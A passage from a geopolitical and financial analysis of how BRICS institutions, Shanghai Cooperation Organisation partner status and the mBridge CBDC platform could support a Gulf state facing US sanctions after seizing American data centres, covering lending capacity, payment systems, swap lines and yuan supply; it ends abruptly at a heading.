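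Loans from BRICS central banks would give the UAE better protection, partly because central banks are harder to intimidate than commercial banks. Washington would hesitate to punish the Reserve Bank of India over a single loan. But the other members would still have to approve the request, and the sums would be small for a country as rich as the UAE.

### Measured against a month of imports

The UAE imported about 1.7 trillion dirhams of non-oil goods in 2024, or nearly $39 billion a month. The table compares that with what BRICS institutions might lend the UAE. The first row describes the UAE's present position, and the others assume that members agree to help and that the payment gets through.

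| Source of money | Amount | UAE imports covered |
|---|---|---|
| CRA, as things stand | Nothing | None |
| One emergency NDB loan of the 2020 kind | $1 billion | Less than a day |
| All NDB lending in an average year | $4 billion | 3 days |
| CRA without an IMF programme, on India's terms | $5.4 billion | 4 days |
| CRA in full, on India's terms | $18 billion | 2 weeks |

The comparison slightly understates how long the $5.4 billion would last, because Emirati traders re-export much of what they import. Excluding those goods, it would cover about a week of imports. But India's terms are generous for a newcomer. South Africa, whose economy is closer in size to the UAE's, can draw only $3 billion without an IMF programme.

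A 90% freeze would still leave the UAE's central bank about $30 billion, which is more than the largest figure in the table. These institutions were designed for countries short of money, but the UAE's problem after a takeover would be being unable to use the money it had.

### Payment systems, running and proposed

A Gulf host would therefore benefit more from a way to keep making payments than from a loan. BRICS has several payment schemes at very different stages, though they get discussed as one project.

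| Scheme | State at the September 2026 summit |
|---|---|
| Trade in members' own currencies | Running, but through ordinary banks and deals between pairs of countries |
| BRICS Pay | Backers demonstrated it in Moscow in 2024; no official network seems to be operating under the name |
| Links between national payment systems | A BRICS task force is studying them |
| Links between members' CBDCs | Under discussion; India wanted them on the agenda |
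| A settlement token | Private researchers have proposed one; BRICS has not adopted it |
| A common currency | No proposal "as of now", according to India |

The name BRICS Pay causes much of the confusion. It belongs to a project from BRICS business circles with strong Russian involvement. The project's backers demonstrated a payment card and QR codes before the Kazan summit. Journalists also use the name for the governments' own work, officially called the BRICS Cross-Border Payments Initiative, which has so far produced reports. The best-known token is the Unit, which its designers want to back 40% with gold and 60% with BRICS currencies.

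The governments have moved very slowly. In Rio the leaders praised their task force for identifying ways "to support the continuation of discussions on the potential for greater interoperability". Interoperability means that one country's payment system can exchange instructions and money with another's. *BRICS builds momentum for local currencies* (Mondal, 2026) reports that fourteen months later, on 10 September 2026, finance ministers and central bank governors said the task force was still studying the matter. They also backed more technical talks on settlement and on depositories, the institutions that hold securities. A workshop earlier in the year had got only as far as comparing members' laws and technical rules.

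The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) had recommended putting a CBDC link on the agenda for the summit India hosted, according to Electronic Payments International (2026). In August the bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, confirmed that members were discussing such links but said they had decided nothing, and he presented the aim as cheaper payments (*BRICS nations discuss linking payment systems and CBDCs, RBI chief says*, Reuters, 2026). The leaders left the CBDC link out of their declaration. They only acknowledged the task force's work and added that there was "no one-size-fits-all approach" (*India's Brics payment pitch falls short of leaders' declaration*, Business Standard, 2026).

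Some of the obstacles are technical. A link between central bank digital currencies (CBDCs) would be little use to countries that have none in circulation. Members' CBDCs are at different stages, and South Africa's central bank is still asking whether it would gain much from one (Payment Expert, 2026). Brazil shut down the platform for its pilot, Drex, in late 2025.

#### India's and Brazil's reservations

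Politics is probably the bigger obstacle, since two of the founders do not want BRICS to mount an open challenge to the dollar.

India's objection is the broader of the two. Its foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, said in December 2024 that India had never favoured de-dollarisation, a deliberate move away from the dollar. At the New Delhi summit, Sudhakar Dalela, the foreign ministry official in charge of economic relations, defended local-currency trade as a practical way to cut transaction costs. Another reason, which India seldom states in public, is that it would hardly want to depend on Beijing for its payments. China's economy is by far the largest in the group, so a shared system might run mostly on yuan.

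Brazil is more divided. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva has long argued that countries should be able to trade without the dollar. But when Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025, soon after President Trump's first tariff threat, its officials made clear they would not pursue a common currency. Brazil therefore seems to have reservations about the method and the risk of American punishment, while India also has reservations about the goal of trading without the dollar.

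BRICS decides by consensus, so both countries can keep a sanctions-proof system from being built by continuing to ask for further study, without leaving the group or casting a veto. Ajay Srivastava, who founded an Indian trade research group, told Business Standard that local-currency trade was unlikely to reach significant volumes without a coordinated plan.

#### Would a working link help?

If the link existed, a Dubai importer could use it to pay a supplier in Mumbai. The importer's bank would send digital dirhams, and the system would exchange them for digital rupees and deliver those to the supplier's bank. No bank in New York would take part, so none could check the names or freeze the money. FXC Intelligence likens the idea to mBridge, which is not a BRICS project.

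The threat of secondary sanctions would remain, however, so a cautious bank in Mumbai would refuse the payment whatever technology carried it. The link would be much more useful if the Indian government ordered its banks to accept Emirati business or designated one bank to handle it, and India could do either without BRICS.

India and the UAE set up local-currency trade without BRICS. Their central banks signed an agreement in July 2023, before BRICS had invited the UAE, and the next month an Indian refiner paid Abu Dhabi's national oil company in rupees for a million barrels of oil. The UAE sells India more than it buys, so if all their trade moved into rupees, the UAE would build up rupees it could not easily spend elsewhere. Russia had that problem by May 2023, when its foreign minister complained of billions of rupees sitting in Indian banks.

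## Partner status in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are only partners in the SCO, so they can attend some meetings but have no say in what the organisation decides. The UAE's seat in BRICS at least gives it a veto over what that group publishes.

### What a partner may do

The SCO's *Regulation on the Status of Dialogue Partner of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* (2008), approved by the members' leaders, sets the terms of dialogue partner status. A country applies through its foreign minister and names the fields in which it wants to cooperate. If the leaders agree, the status takes effect once the country signs a memorandum listing those fields.

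Within the listed fields, a partner may attend meetings of ministers and working groups, as well as conferences, festivals and sports competitions. It may speak there, receive papers that are not restricted and cast an "advisory vote", which does not bind the members. It may not help prepare or sign the SCO's documents, and it takes no part in decisions. Partners pay their own costs. They have no right to attend the annual leaders' summit without an invitation.

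Partners may need the members' goodwill to attend even the smaller meetings. At the start of each year, the SCO Secretariat sends them a list of events that they "may be invited to attend", subject to coordination with the members.

The memoranda can be broad. The one Laos signed in July 2026 covers security, the economy, law, infrastructure, culture and innovation, according to the SCO (2026). Under a similarly worded memorandum, a sanctioned Gulf host could raise its problems at a meeting of economy ministers. A sentence would enter the ministers' final text only if a member proposed it and no other member objected.

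The regulation never obliges members to help a partner. It lets the leaders withdraw the status from a partner that acts against the organisation or its principles, and a partner can leave just by sending a notice.

### The Gulf partners and the change of name

Five of the six Gulf Cooperation Council states are partners. Oman is the exception.

| Country | Leaders' decision | Memorandum signed |
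|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 17 September 2021 | 16 September 2022 |
| Qatar | 17 September 2021 | 14 September 2022 |
| UAE | 16 September 2022 | 5 May 2023 |
| Kuwait | 16 September 2022 | 5 May 2023 |
| Bahrain | September 2022 | 14 July 2023 |

The SCO's list dates decision No 9, on Bahrain, to 10 September 2022. This is probably a mistake, because the leaders took decisions Nos 8 and 10 at their Samarkand summit on 16 September.

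SCO leaders decided at their summit in Tianjin, China, on 1 September 2025 to merge the observer and dialogue partner grades into a single SCO partner status. Interfax's *Laos receives SCO partner status* (2025) reported that 17 states would hold it. Ten months later, however, Laos signed its memorandum as a "Dialogue Partner".

The old label remained in use because the SCO's founding Charter provides for observers and dialogue partners, and the leaders had not yet amended it. According to IPD, a Pakistani research centre that keeps an SCO database, the Secretariat said that everyone would keep their existing status until the members formally made the change. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said on 24 July 2026 that the single category was still to be announced, the Russian news site Life.ru reported. It would cover the 17 states if they did not object.

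The leaders signed a protocol amending the Charter at their next summit, in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, on 1 September 2026. BelTA's *SCO leaders sign documents on cooperation at Bishkek summit* (2026), from the Belarusian state news agency, reports that the protocol introduces the "SCO Partner" category, makes two security centres permanent bodies and gives English official status. All ten members must ratify the protocol, which could take years. The leaders had signed an agreement on one of the two centres earlier, in Tianjin, and IPD finds that only Belarus and Kyrgyzstan have ratified it since.

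The protocol probably gives partners no new rights. The SCO has not published the text, but BelTA describes a change to the name of the category. Partners' rights are set out in the 2008 regulation, which the leaders can amend on the day they meet without changing the Charter. There is no sign that they have done so. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are still legally dialogue partners, with an advisory vote.

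### Money and computing at the Bishkek summit

The SCO does not yet have a development bank, though one might eventually lend to a Gulf host. Members first discussed a bank in 2010 and agreed in Tianjin to create it. Bland (2026), in *SCO Summit Delivers Institutional Reform but Leaves Development Bank Unsettled*, reports that the Bishkek summit produced no founding agreement, capital commitment or launch date. Kyrgyzstan wants the headquarters in Bishkek, and Kazakhstan made a rival offer at the summit. In the Bishkek Declaration, the leaders noted progress among the members concerned. The Wire (2026) points out that this wording, which the leaders also used for their plan to settle more trade in national currencies, leaves open which countries would take part.

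Partners can join the talks about the bank. Akchabar, a Kyrgyz financial news site, reports that their delegations attended the second round in Xi'an, China, in April 2026. Attendance grew from 20 countries at the third round in May to 28 at the fourth in June, according to the SCO (2026), and 29 at the fifth in September. The SCO has ten members and 17 partners and observers, 27 countries in all. At least two countries at the September round must therefore have had no SCO status, so a Gulf host could perhaps have joined the talks without being a partner.

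The members are still negotiating who may join the bank, so it is undecided whether partners could own shares in it or borrow from it. If it opens to the Gulf, it is more likely to seek capital from the UAE and Saudi Arabia than to provide them with any. If it raised money in dollars, it would also face the same difficulty with American sanctions as the New Development Bank.

The SCO already has one working financial body, the Interbank Consortium, a network of members' national banks founded in 2005. China promised it 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in loans for 2026 to 2029. That amount would cover little more than a day of the UAE's non-oil imports, and the loans are for members' banks.

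Iran's experience with the consortium is discouraging. Iran became a full member of the SCO in July 2023. More than three years later, in the Chinese text of the Bishkek Declaration, the leaders were still calling for the question of admitting Iran's designated bank to be settled quickly. In the SCO's unofficial English translation, they instead welcome the bank's integration, but IPD notes that an Iranian institution attended the consortium's council in July 2026 only as a guest. The members have not explained the delay. An obvious reason would be fear that their own banks could lose their dollar accounts, which would apply equally to admitting a bank from a Gulf state under American sanctions.

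IPD attributes the SCO's many agreements and lack of money to its consensus rule. Members can sign a document as long as none of them objects, but to fund something, ten governments must each decide to pay. The leaders approved 28 documents in Bishkek, including a statement on helping countries hit by emergencies. The statement grew out of a Kyrgyz proposal for a special account to be used after natural disasters, not for countries under sanctions. It is unclear whether the members accepted the account.

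Another of the 28 documents is a concept for regional data centres, computing capacity and an AI industry, according to CADE's *SCO expands cooperation on AI, computing and information security* (2026). The leaders do not seem to have announced a site, a budget or any rules on who may take part, and they left the concept out of their declaration. CADE also reports that members signed a memorandum on AI cooperation, which its title limits to member states. China separately announced an AI application centre with "SCO countries" and 100 technology projects over three years, and these may be open to partners.

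Before a takeover, a Gulf state would gain little from shared SCO computing, because pooling capacity with China, Russia and Iran would put its next shipment of American chips at risk. After a takeover, that objection would disappear and Chinese engineers or chips might be very welcome, but the state could ask Beijing for them directly.

The SCO has produced one phrase that a host government might use to defend taking over an American data centre. In a July 2026 statement, its foreign ministers called for a digital environment based on "respect for the technological sovereignty of states" (SCO, 2026). They did not define technological sovereignty, and they were certainly not referring to the seizure of data centres.

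### What Iran received as a full member

Iran's case shows roughly the most support a partner could hope for from the SCO, because Iran is a full member and has suffered an attack much worse than a freeze of its reserves.

The day after Israel bombed Iran in June 2025, the SCO (2025) issued a statement that named Israel and "strongly condemn[ed]" the strikes. India dissociated itself from the statement. Ten weeks later, in Tianjin, all the leaders, including India's prime minister, condemned Israel and the United States by name.

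The attack that began on 28 February 2026 was much bigger and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in its opening hours, but the SCO's language was weaker. In a statement on 2 March, the members expressed "serious concern", called the use of force unacceptable and declared solidarity with Iran, but did not name the attackers (SCO, 2026). The next day the secretary-general, Nurlan Yermekbayev, briefed Iran's ambassador in Beijing on the organisation's "political and diplomatic response measures", according to the SCO (2026). In Bishkek six months later, the leaders condemned the strikes as a breach of international law and offered condolences for Khamenei, but again did not name the attackers.

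There is no record of the SCO giving Iran material help. In *As It Turns 25, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization Reflects the New World*, Umarov (2026) goes further and finds that no member, observer or partner has ever received real support from the organisation against an existential threat. Individual members have traded with Iran despite sanctions, but under their own arrangements. The SCO's most practical support for Iran may have been a counter-terrorism exercise that Iran hosted in Tabriz in December 2025, less than three months before the bombing.

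Umarov explains that the SCO was never meant for mutual defence. The founders wanted to settle their borders after the Soviet collapse, and later to cooperate against terrorism, separatism and extremism at home. They then admitted India and Pakistan, whose rivalry makes agreement even harder. Russia, a founder, has also been disappointed. The other members would not recognise Crimea as Russian in 2014, and at the Bishkek summit Modi publicly urged President Putin to end the war in Ukraine.

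The SCO gave its Gulf partners less support than it gave Iran. By the time its members issued their March statement, Iran was firing on all five Gulf partners, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain. The members called on "all parties" to exercise restraint but did not mention these attacks. Two days later the foreign ministers of ASEAN (2026), the Southeast Asian group, listed all five among the countries under Iranian attack, although none of them belongs to ASEAN.

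The difference arises because Iran can veto an SCO text and the UAE can veto a BRICS text, but an SCO partner cannot even help draft SCO texts.

The SCO could back a Gulf partner more easily in a dispute with Washington over compute than in a dispute with an SCO member. Its leaders also agree in principle about sanctions. In Bishkek they opposed "unilateral coercive measures" that breach the UN Charter or world trade rules, a week after the United States had widened its threat of secondary sanctions against anyone doing business with Iran. They might issue a similar statement for a sanctioned host, perhaps even naming it. But they did not promise to keep trading with Iran, which is a full member, and they would have less reason to promise that to a partner.

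### Access to leaders and a signal to Washington

The best case for partner status is that a partner can meet the leaders of China, Russia, India and Central Asia in one place without committing itself to any of them. This holds even if the SCO would not come to its aid. The status also reminds Washington that the partner has other friends. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Granted Dialogue Partner Status in Shanghai Cooperation Organization* (2023) presented the status as part of an effort to build "balanced and diversified partnerships". Umarov thinks the looseness that makes the SCO useless as an alliance attracts smaller countries, since the organisation demands no exclusive loyalty.

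The Gulf states have made some use of this access. After the Tianjin summit, Qatar's foreign minister and representatives of Bahrain and Kuwait attended an SCO meeting, apparently the prime ministers' meeting in Moscow in November 2025.

The SCO's official account of the Bishkek summit, *The 26th Meeting of the Council of Heads of State* (2026), lists no Gulf state among the guests. It lists Mongolia, Azerbaijan, Armenia, Egypt, Laos and Turkey, as well as Vietnam and Togo, which are not partners. A partly different list from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) also includes no Gulf leader.

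Senior Gulf officials may have stayed away from Bishkek because they had little to gain there. A rich oil exporter can get a meeting with almost any Asian leader, and the UAE's foreign minister discussed relations with Kazakhstan by telephone with his counterpart in October 2026. The war is another possible reason, since American and Iranian strikes had resumed two days before the meeting and Iran's president attended. But he was also in New Delhi for the BRICS summit less than two weeks later, and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi and the Saudi foreign minister still went.

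Partner status is a weak signal to Washington because so many of America's friends have it. Turkey, a member of NATO, has been a dialogue partner since 2013. Bahrain, which hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, and Qatar, which hosts the largest American air base in the region, are also partners. To send a convincing signal, a government has to give something up, which is close to the test that Lim and Cooper apply to hedging. Partner status requires little more than some travel expenses.

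Consistent with this reading, the United States has approved chip sales to both countries and does not appear to have asked either to give up its place in the SCO. American officials may well have feared losing the Gulf to China, and a defender of partner status could argue that it signalled this risk and made them more generous. But Chinese technology companies and oil sales in yuan gave them much better grounds for that fear than an advisory vote did.

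An application for full membership would be harder for Washington to ignore. But Iran would have to agree to it, and a Gulf state that was admitted would have the same claim on the SCO that Iran had in February 2026.

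## mBridge and the supply of yuan

mBridge is the most plausible protection of the three because it moves money, while BRICS and the SCO mostly issue statements. The UAE is the only Gulf state still taking part. The Saudi central bank stopped participating in May 2025 but confirmed this publicly only in September 2026, so many lists of members wrongly include it. The remaining participants are the monetary authorities of mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Thailand and the UAE.

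An mBridge payment can go from Abu Dhabi to China without passing through an American bank, but the host would still need yuan and a bank in China willing to accept them.

### One payment from Dubai to Shenzhen

Suppose the Dubai importer who bought cooling equipment from South Korea buys the next batch from a manufacturer in Shenzhen, for 13.5 million yuan (about $2 million). Its bank is First Abu Dhabi Bank, which took part in mBridge's first pilot. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Swiss-based institution owned by central banks, helped to design the system. The payment would follow the steps that BIS's *Project mBridge* (2022) sets out:

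1. The importer tells its bank to pay, and the bank takes about 7.3 million dirhams off its account.
2. The bank asks the UAE's central bank to issue the same amount in digital dirhams. The central bank deducts the money from the bank's ordinary reserve account and puts digital dirhams in its wallet on the ledger.
3. The bank exchanges its digital dirhams for e-CNY, China's digital yuan, with another bank that holds some. The two banks agree on a rate elsewhere. A program on the ledger then makes both transfers at once, or neither if one side fails to deliver.
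4. First Abu Dhabi Bank checks the payment against money-laundering rules and sanctions lists, then sends a request to the manufacturer's bank. That bank makes its own checks and accepts. The e-CNY moves from one wallet to the other.
5. The manufacturer's bank returns the e-CNY to the People's Bank of China, the country's central bank, which adds 13.5 million yuan to its reserve account. The bank then credits the manufacturer.

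None of these steps has to involve New York. The banks don't need a dollar account or a SWIFT message, and no American bank sees the names of the parties. Step 4 takes seconds, according to BIS's *Project mBridge Update* (2023), although the checks before it can take much longer.

Step 3 is the most likely to fail after a takeover. The bank that sells the e-CNY is paid in digital dirhams, which are a claim on the UAE's central bank. If Washington had blocked that central bank, anyone accepting digital dirhams would be dealing with a blocked institution. E-CNY doesn't carry that risk because it is a claim on the People's Bank of China. A sanctioned host would therefore want to skip step 3 and pay with yuan it already had.

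Banks also mostly avoided exchanging currency on mBridge in the 2022 pilot, for more ordinary reasons. Over six weeks, 20 commercial banks made 164 payments and exchanges worth $22.1 million, but only about $750,000 of that was currency exchange. They exchanged 19,000 digital dirhams, or roughly $5,200. Many banks got the foreign currency they needed from accounts they already held with other banks. Some central banks required them to clear their digital balances by the end of the day, which left little time for trading. The BIS planned to add a way to set exchange rates on the ledger, and the members may have done so since.

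Another rule would make the host dependent on Chinese commercial banks. Only a bank in the issuing country can obtain a digital currency from its central bank or return it. If First Abu Dhabi Bank had e-CNY left over, it could not exchange it for ordinary yuan at China's central bank. It would have to spend the e-CNY or find a Chinese bank to take it. During the pilot, the Thai subsidiary of Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) did this for Thai banks through its head office. ICBC also has a branch in Abu Dhabi, which might offer the same help.

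At most five parties can read the details of a payment: the two commercial banks, their central banks and the central bank that issued the currency. In the Shenzhen example, the Emirati and Chinese central banks could see who paid whom, but those of Thailand and Hong Kong could not. Washington would lose the kind of access to payment details that helped it find Iranian front companies at Banque Misr. Beijing could read every payment in e-CNY, even one between an Emirati bank and a Thai bank.

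The mBridge pilot excluded payments in a currency foreign to both sides because the central banks feared that such payments would displace local money. It is unclear whether the members allow them now. If they don't, the host could use its e-CNY on the ledger only with banks in China.

### Who can change the system

Each central bank runs a validator, a computer that votes on whether to accept new transactions. Commercial banks connect to the ledger but have no vote. The software is meant to work correctly even if some validators fail or send false information. A system like this with five validators can usually tolerate one faulty validator and needs four to agree. If mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau, Thailand and the UAE have one equal vote each, the three authorities under Chinese sovereignty can't approve transactions alone, but any two members can halt the ledger. The actual thresholds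 may differ because mBridge has adopted Dashing, a protocol that adjusts them to network conditions.

Control over the currencies probably matters more than votes. Each central bank decides which foreign banks may hold its digital money, how much and for how long. The UAE could connect any Emirati bank to mBridge, even one under American sanctions, but the People's Bank of China could still refuse to let that bank hold e-CNY.

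China also has a strong technical position. When the BIS published its design in 2022, five institutions had votes on the steering committee, which the BIS chaired. The People's Bank's digital currency institute chaired the technology group, and the UAE's central bank chaired the business group. The institute's head, Mu Changchun, co-invented Dashing. All the participating central banks can inspect the code, so the UAE could in principle run a copy, but it would be a poor substitute because nobody could issue e-CNY on it.

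The BIS left mBridge in October 2024. Ya Libnan's *Saudi Arabia quits China-led mBridge digital currency project, FT reports* (2026) says full control passed to the central banks. By 2023 the project had added an administrator, which has a contract with each central bank. The members do not appear to have said who the administrator is now or to have published their current rules. In June 2026 China was preparing a commercial launch, according to PYMNTS's *China Takes On Swift With New Cross-Border Payment System* (2026).

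Rie Nakata of the Daiwa Institute of Research, a Japanese research company, stresses that mBridge's members manage the ledger jointly, which makes it hard for one country to control payments (Nakata, 2026, *中国：デジタル人民元の国際化を後押しするmBridgeプロジェクトとは*). This is a fair description of the ledger, but about 95% of the money on it is e-CNY, and Beijing alone decides who can have it.

#### Why the BIS left

Agustín Carstens, then head of the BIS, called its departure from mBridge a graduation and said that "mBridge is not the BRICS bridge", as quoted in The Block's *China-led cross-border CBDC platform mBridge surges past $55 billion in transaction volume* (2026). The BIS denied any political motive. But Ma (2026), in *China suffers another setback in effort to de-dollarize global finance*, reports that the United States had lobbied the BIS to leave, and Kim (2026), in *China's mBridge CBDC Platform Settled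 $69bn in 18 Months, PBOC Official Says*, attributes the exit to fears that mBridge could help countries evade Western sanctions.

The timing supports the political explanation. Carstens announced the exit about a week after the BRICS summit in Kazan, where Russia had promoted payments outside the dollar system. But mBridge had reached a working version that June, which is when the BIS often hands a project over, so both motives may have played a part. The exit helps a Gulf host by ending the indirect influence the Federal Reserve had over the project through its seat on the BIS's board, but it also leaves banks that worry about American sanctions without a respectable sponsor to point to.

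### The Gulf's part

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2021 | The UAE's central bank joins the project, which takes the name mBridge. |
| August to September 2022 | Five banks in the UAE take part in the pilot. |
| 11 June 2023 | The Saudi central bank becomes an observer. |
| 5 June 2024 | mBridge reaches a basic version able to carry real payments. The Saudi central bank becomes a participant. |
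| 13 May 2025 | The Saudi central bank finishes its tests and stops taking part. |
| November 2025 | The UAE makes its first government payment over mBridge and then a live payment to China. |

The UAE's first government payment, announced on 11 November 2025, was between the federal finance ministry and Dubai's finance department. It took under two minutes, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance and Dubai Finance conduct first government transaction* (2025). The payment tested whether their systems worked with the central bank's. It is not evidence about sanctions, because dirham payments inside the UAE never had to go through New York.

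Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's vice president and the chairman of its central bank, made the payment to China about a week later, while meeting the governor of the People's Bank in Abu Dhabi. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Makes First Cross-Border Digital Currency Payment to China* calls it the country's first payment abroad in a central bank digital currency. That can only mean the first on the live system, since the Central Bank of the UAE's *CBUAE completes the first real-value cross-border payment transactions* (2022) had reported the pilot's payments three years earlier.

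Sheikh Mansour used a new platform called Jisr, Arabic for "bridge", which seems to be the Emirati part of mBridge. CoinGeek reports that Jisr was to handle payments between the UAE and China first and reach other mBridge members in 2026. The two countries also linked their instant-payment systems and issued a joint payment card. By June 2026 the Central Bank of the UAE (2026) was describing mBridge as launched, and a 2023 law had already made the digital dirham full legal tender. The UAE has therefore gone well beyond research, though it has not published how much money it sends or receives this way.

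#### The Saudi exit

Saudi Arabia's central bank told Asharq Al-Awsat that it had worked on mBridge only in a test environment and made no real payments, Al-Eqtisadiah reports. It had joined as an observer, alongside more than 25 central banks and international bodies, including the New York Federal Reserve's innovation centre. When it became a participant in 2024, some experts expected wider use of local currencies in the oil trade with China, according to *Saudi Central Bank joins mBridge for better cross-border payments* (Zhou, 2024). Eleven months later, its participation had ended.

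The central bank says it ended its tests as planned. One person told the Financial Times that it would be wrong to infer American pressure. Another said the central bank no longer wanted a public role but was still engaging discreetly. The tests ended on 13 May 2025, the day President Trump arrived in Riyadh and Nvidia announced its first large chip sale to Humain. This may well be a coincidence, and no evidence connects the end of the tests with the chips.

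If Riyadh did leave partly to please Washington, it gave up little. It has already tested the software, so it could presumably rejoin faster than a newcomer could join. But it would need China's consent and would be asking for it during a crisis.

### How much money has moved

Reuters' *mBridge* (2026) reports that the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation, put payments on the mBridge platform at $55.5 billion, in more than 4,000 transactions. Mu Changchun later gave a higher figure of nearly 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion) for June 2024 to the end of 2025.

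Different dates probably explain most of the gap. Nakata cites a Chinese government total of 387.2 billion yuan up to the end of November 2025. At just under seven yuan to the dollar, that equals the Atlantic Council's $55.5 billion. The Atlantic Council figure is therefore probably the Chinese total converted to dollars, and there is no independent check on either. Their different starting dates hardly matter, because the 2022 pilot moved so little money.

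That leaves about 113 billion yuan for December 2025, a very busy month. The People's Bank may have rounded up or counted more than payments. In the pilot, counting the issue and redemption of digital money as well as payments would have more than doubled the total, from $22 million to $46 million.

By the Atlantic Council's figures, the average payment was a little under $14 million, about a hundred times the pilot's average. The platform handled an average of about 220 payments and $3.1 billion a month over the 18 months from June 2024. The People's Bank's total implies about $3.7 billion a month.

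E-CNY made up about 95% of the value in both counts, so the other currencies came to about $2.8 billion in total by November 2025, or some $150 million a month. Even if all of that had been digital dirhams, a month's worth would have paid for about three hours of the UAE's non-oil imports. In the pilot, by contrast, digital dirhams made up almost three-quarters of the value, because banks used them for their own large transfers between the UAE and the other three jurisdictions, not for customers' trade.

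The flow has also been uneven. The table adds two more totals. Tsinghua PBCSF (2025), a finance school in Beijing, reported more than 100 billion yuan by mid-2025, and Wu (2026), in *Chinese bank touts digital currency platform's largest transfers yet*, reported more than 600 billion by late June 2026.

| Period | Added (billion yuan) | Average per month (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 to mid-2025 | About 100 | About 8 |
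| Mid-2025 to November 2025 | About 290 | About 50 |
| December 2025 | Up to 113 | Up to 113 |
| January to June 2026 | About 100 | About 17 |

On these figures, mBridge grew very fast in the second half of 2025 and then slowed sharply. The totals are rounded, so the real pattern may be smoother. A few customers can also change a month's figure a lot. In June 2026, Bank of China sent 11.3 billion yuan ($1.7 billion) abroad for one company, about two-thirds of the average monthly flow in the first half of 2026. Headlines about surging volumes are therefore weak evidence that ordinary trade has moved to mBridge.

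Bank of China's $1.7 billion transfer, which arrived the same day, is better evidence of mBridge's capacity. If the system can handle a single payment that large, a Gulf host would probably be held back by a shortage of yuan rather than by the system's capacity.

### Where the host would get yuan

#### Oil sales

The obvious way for a Gulf state to earn yuan is to sell oil to China. A Chinese refinery would have its bank pay Abu Dhabi's national oil company in yuan. The oil company would sell the yuan for dirhams to Emirati importers, who would use the yuan to buy Chinese goods.

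According to Chinese customs figures, China bought about $36 billion of goods from the UAE in 2024, much of it oil and gas, and sold the UAE about $66 billion. If Chinese buyers had paid for everything in yuan, the UAE would have earned about $3 billion worth a month but owed its Chinese suppliers about $5.5 billion, leaving it about $2.5 billion short each month before it bought anything from other countries.

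In trade with India, the UAE would instead end up with too many rupees. Saudi Arabia sold China about $57 billion of goods in 2024 and bought about $50 billion, so it could cover its Chinese imports with yuan earned from its exports. The UAE could not, although it has stayed in mBridge and Saudi Arabia has left.

The UAE's gap would be smaller in practice. Dubai re-exports many of the Chinese goods it imports, and could ask the buyers of those goods to pay in yuan or stop importing for them. The UAE could also sell China more oil, if tankers could get through.

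Neither Gulf state is known to sell much oil for yuan now. The best-known Gulf energy deal in yuan came in March 2023, when a Chinese state company bought a cargo of Emirati liquefied natural gas through an exchange in Shanghai, but the seller was TotalEnergies, a French company. Saudi Arabia has considered pricing some of its oil in yuan since at least 2022, as Ma notes, but it needs dollars to defend its peg. The UAE warned in April that it might turn to yuan, which would be inconvenient for it for the same reason.

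That could change. Alisha Chhangani of the Atlantic Council told Reuters that mBridge would probably focus more on energy and commodity trade, where China is already a dominant buyer. If Gulf producers had taken yuan for several years before a crisis, they would already have contracts, accounts and savings in place. At present, a host would have to arrange most of this once a crisis had begun.

#### Swap lines

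A swap line would provide yuan faster than new oil contracts would. The UAE's central bank would borrow yuan from the People's Bank of China, with dirhams as security. It would then lend the yuan to Emirati banks, whose customers would spend it.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 35 billion yuan (about $5.2 billion) | 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) |
| Agreed | November 2023, as a renewal | November 2023 |
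| Term | Five years, to November 2028 | Three years, to November 2026 |
| UAE or Saudi goods imports covered | About 4 days | About 11 days |

The figures for the Saudi line come from the Chinese news site Guancha (2026), which reports that the line is meant to widen use of the two currencies and make trade and investment easier. The line was due to expire in November 2026 unless the two central banks renewed it.

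The swap lines are more useful than the last row suggests, because the host would spend yuan mainly on Chinese goods. The UAE's $5.2 billion line would cover its trade gap with China for about two months. But a swap is a loan, so the UAE would have to earn yuan to repay it, and its trade with China leaves it none to spare.

China and the Gulf states have published the size of these lines but not the full terms. Argentina's case suggests that a borrower may not be able to use the full amount. Its line was for 130 billion yuan, but at first it could freely spend only 35 billion. China agreed to release more in October 2023, then reportedly suspended the increase after Javier Milei, a harsh critic of Beijing, won the presidency. Argentina did use yuan for some of its payments to the International Monetary Fund. So yuan can settle debts outside China when the creditor is willing, but Beijing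 can decide how much yuan a borrower gets.

A Gulf host might do better than Argentina, which was close to bankruptcy. The UAE has oil to pledge, and Washington could not freeze yuan held at the People's Bank. China could also raise the borrowing limit overnight, but it could refuse or attach conditions, as the US Treasury could with a credit for the UAE.

#### CIPS and ordinary yuan accounts

The host would probably move most of its yuan through the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) rather than mBridge. CIPS clears payments in ordinary yuan between commercial banks. Direct members have accounts in the system, and other banks connect through those members. First Abu Dhabi Bank signed up as a direct member in 2025. The Dubai branch of Agricultural Bank of China has cleared yuan for banks in the UAE since 2016.

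CIPS handled 674 billion yuan a day in May 2026, according to Kim, more than mBridge had carried in its whole existence. A CIPS payment from Dubai to Shenzhen avoids New York just as an mBridge payment does. The advantage comes from paying in yuan, and digital money adds only a little.

mBridge does have one clear advantage over CIPS in a crisis. More than 80% of CIPS transactions still rely on SWIFT messages, so an Emirati bank cut off from SWIFT would have to send its instructions another way. CIPS has a messaging service of its own, but many foreign banks have not connected to it. mBridge carries the instruction and the money together.

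China seems to regard these systems as complementary. A Tsinghua University study by Lu, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) treats e-CNY, CIPS and mBridge as three parts of one structure. The People's Bank has set up an international operations centre for e-CNY in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *China's digital RMB transactions top 14.2 trillion yuan* (2025). The bank has since introduced a second e-CNY service for payments abroad, which had 26 banks by mid-June 2026. If one channel closed, the host might be able to use another, but all of them depend on Beijing's permission.

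#### What yuan can buy

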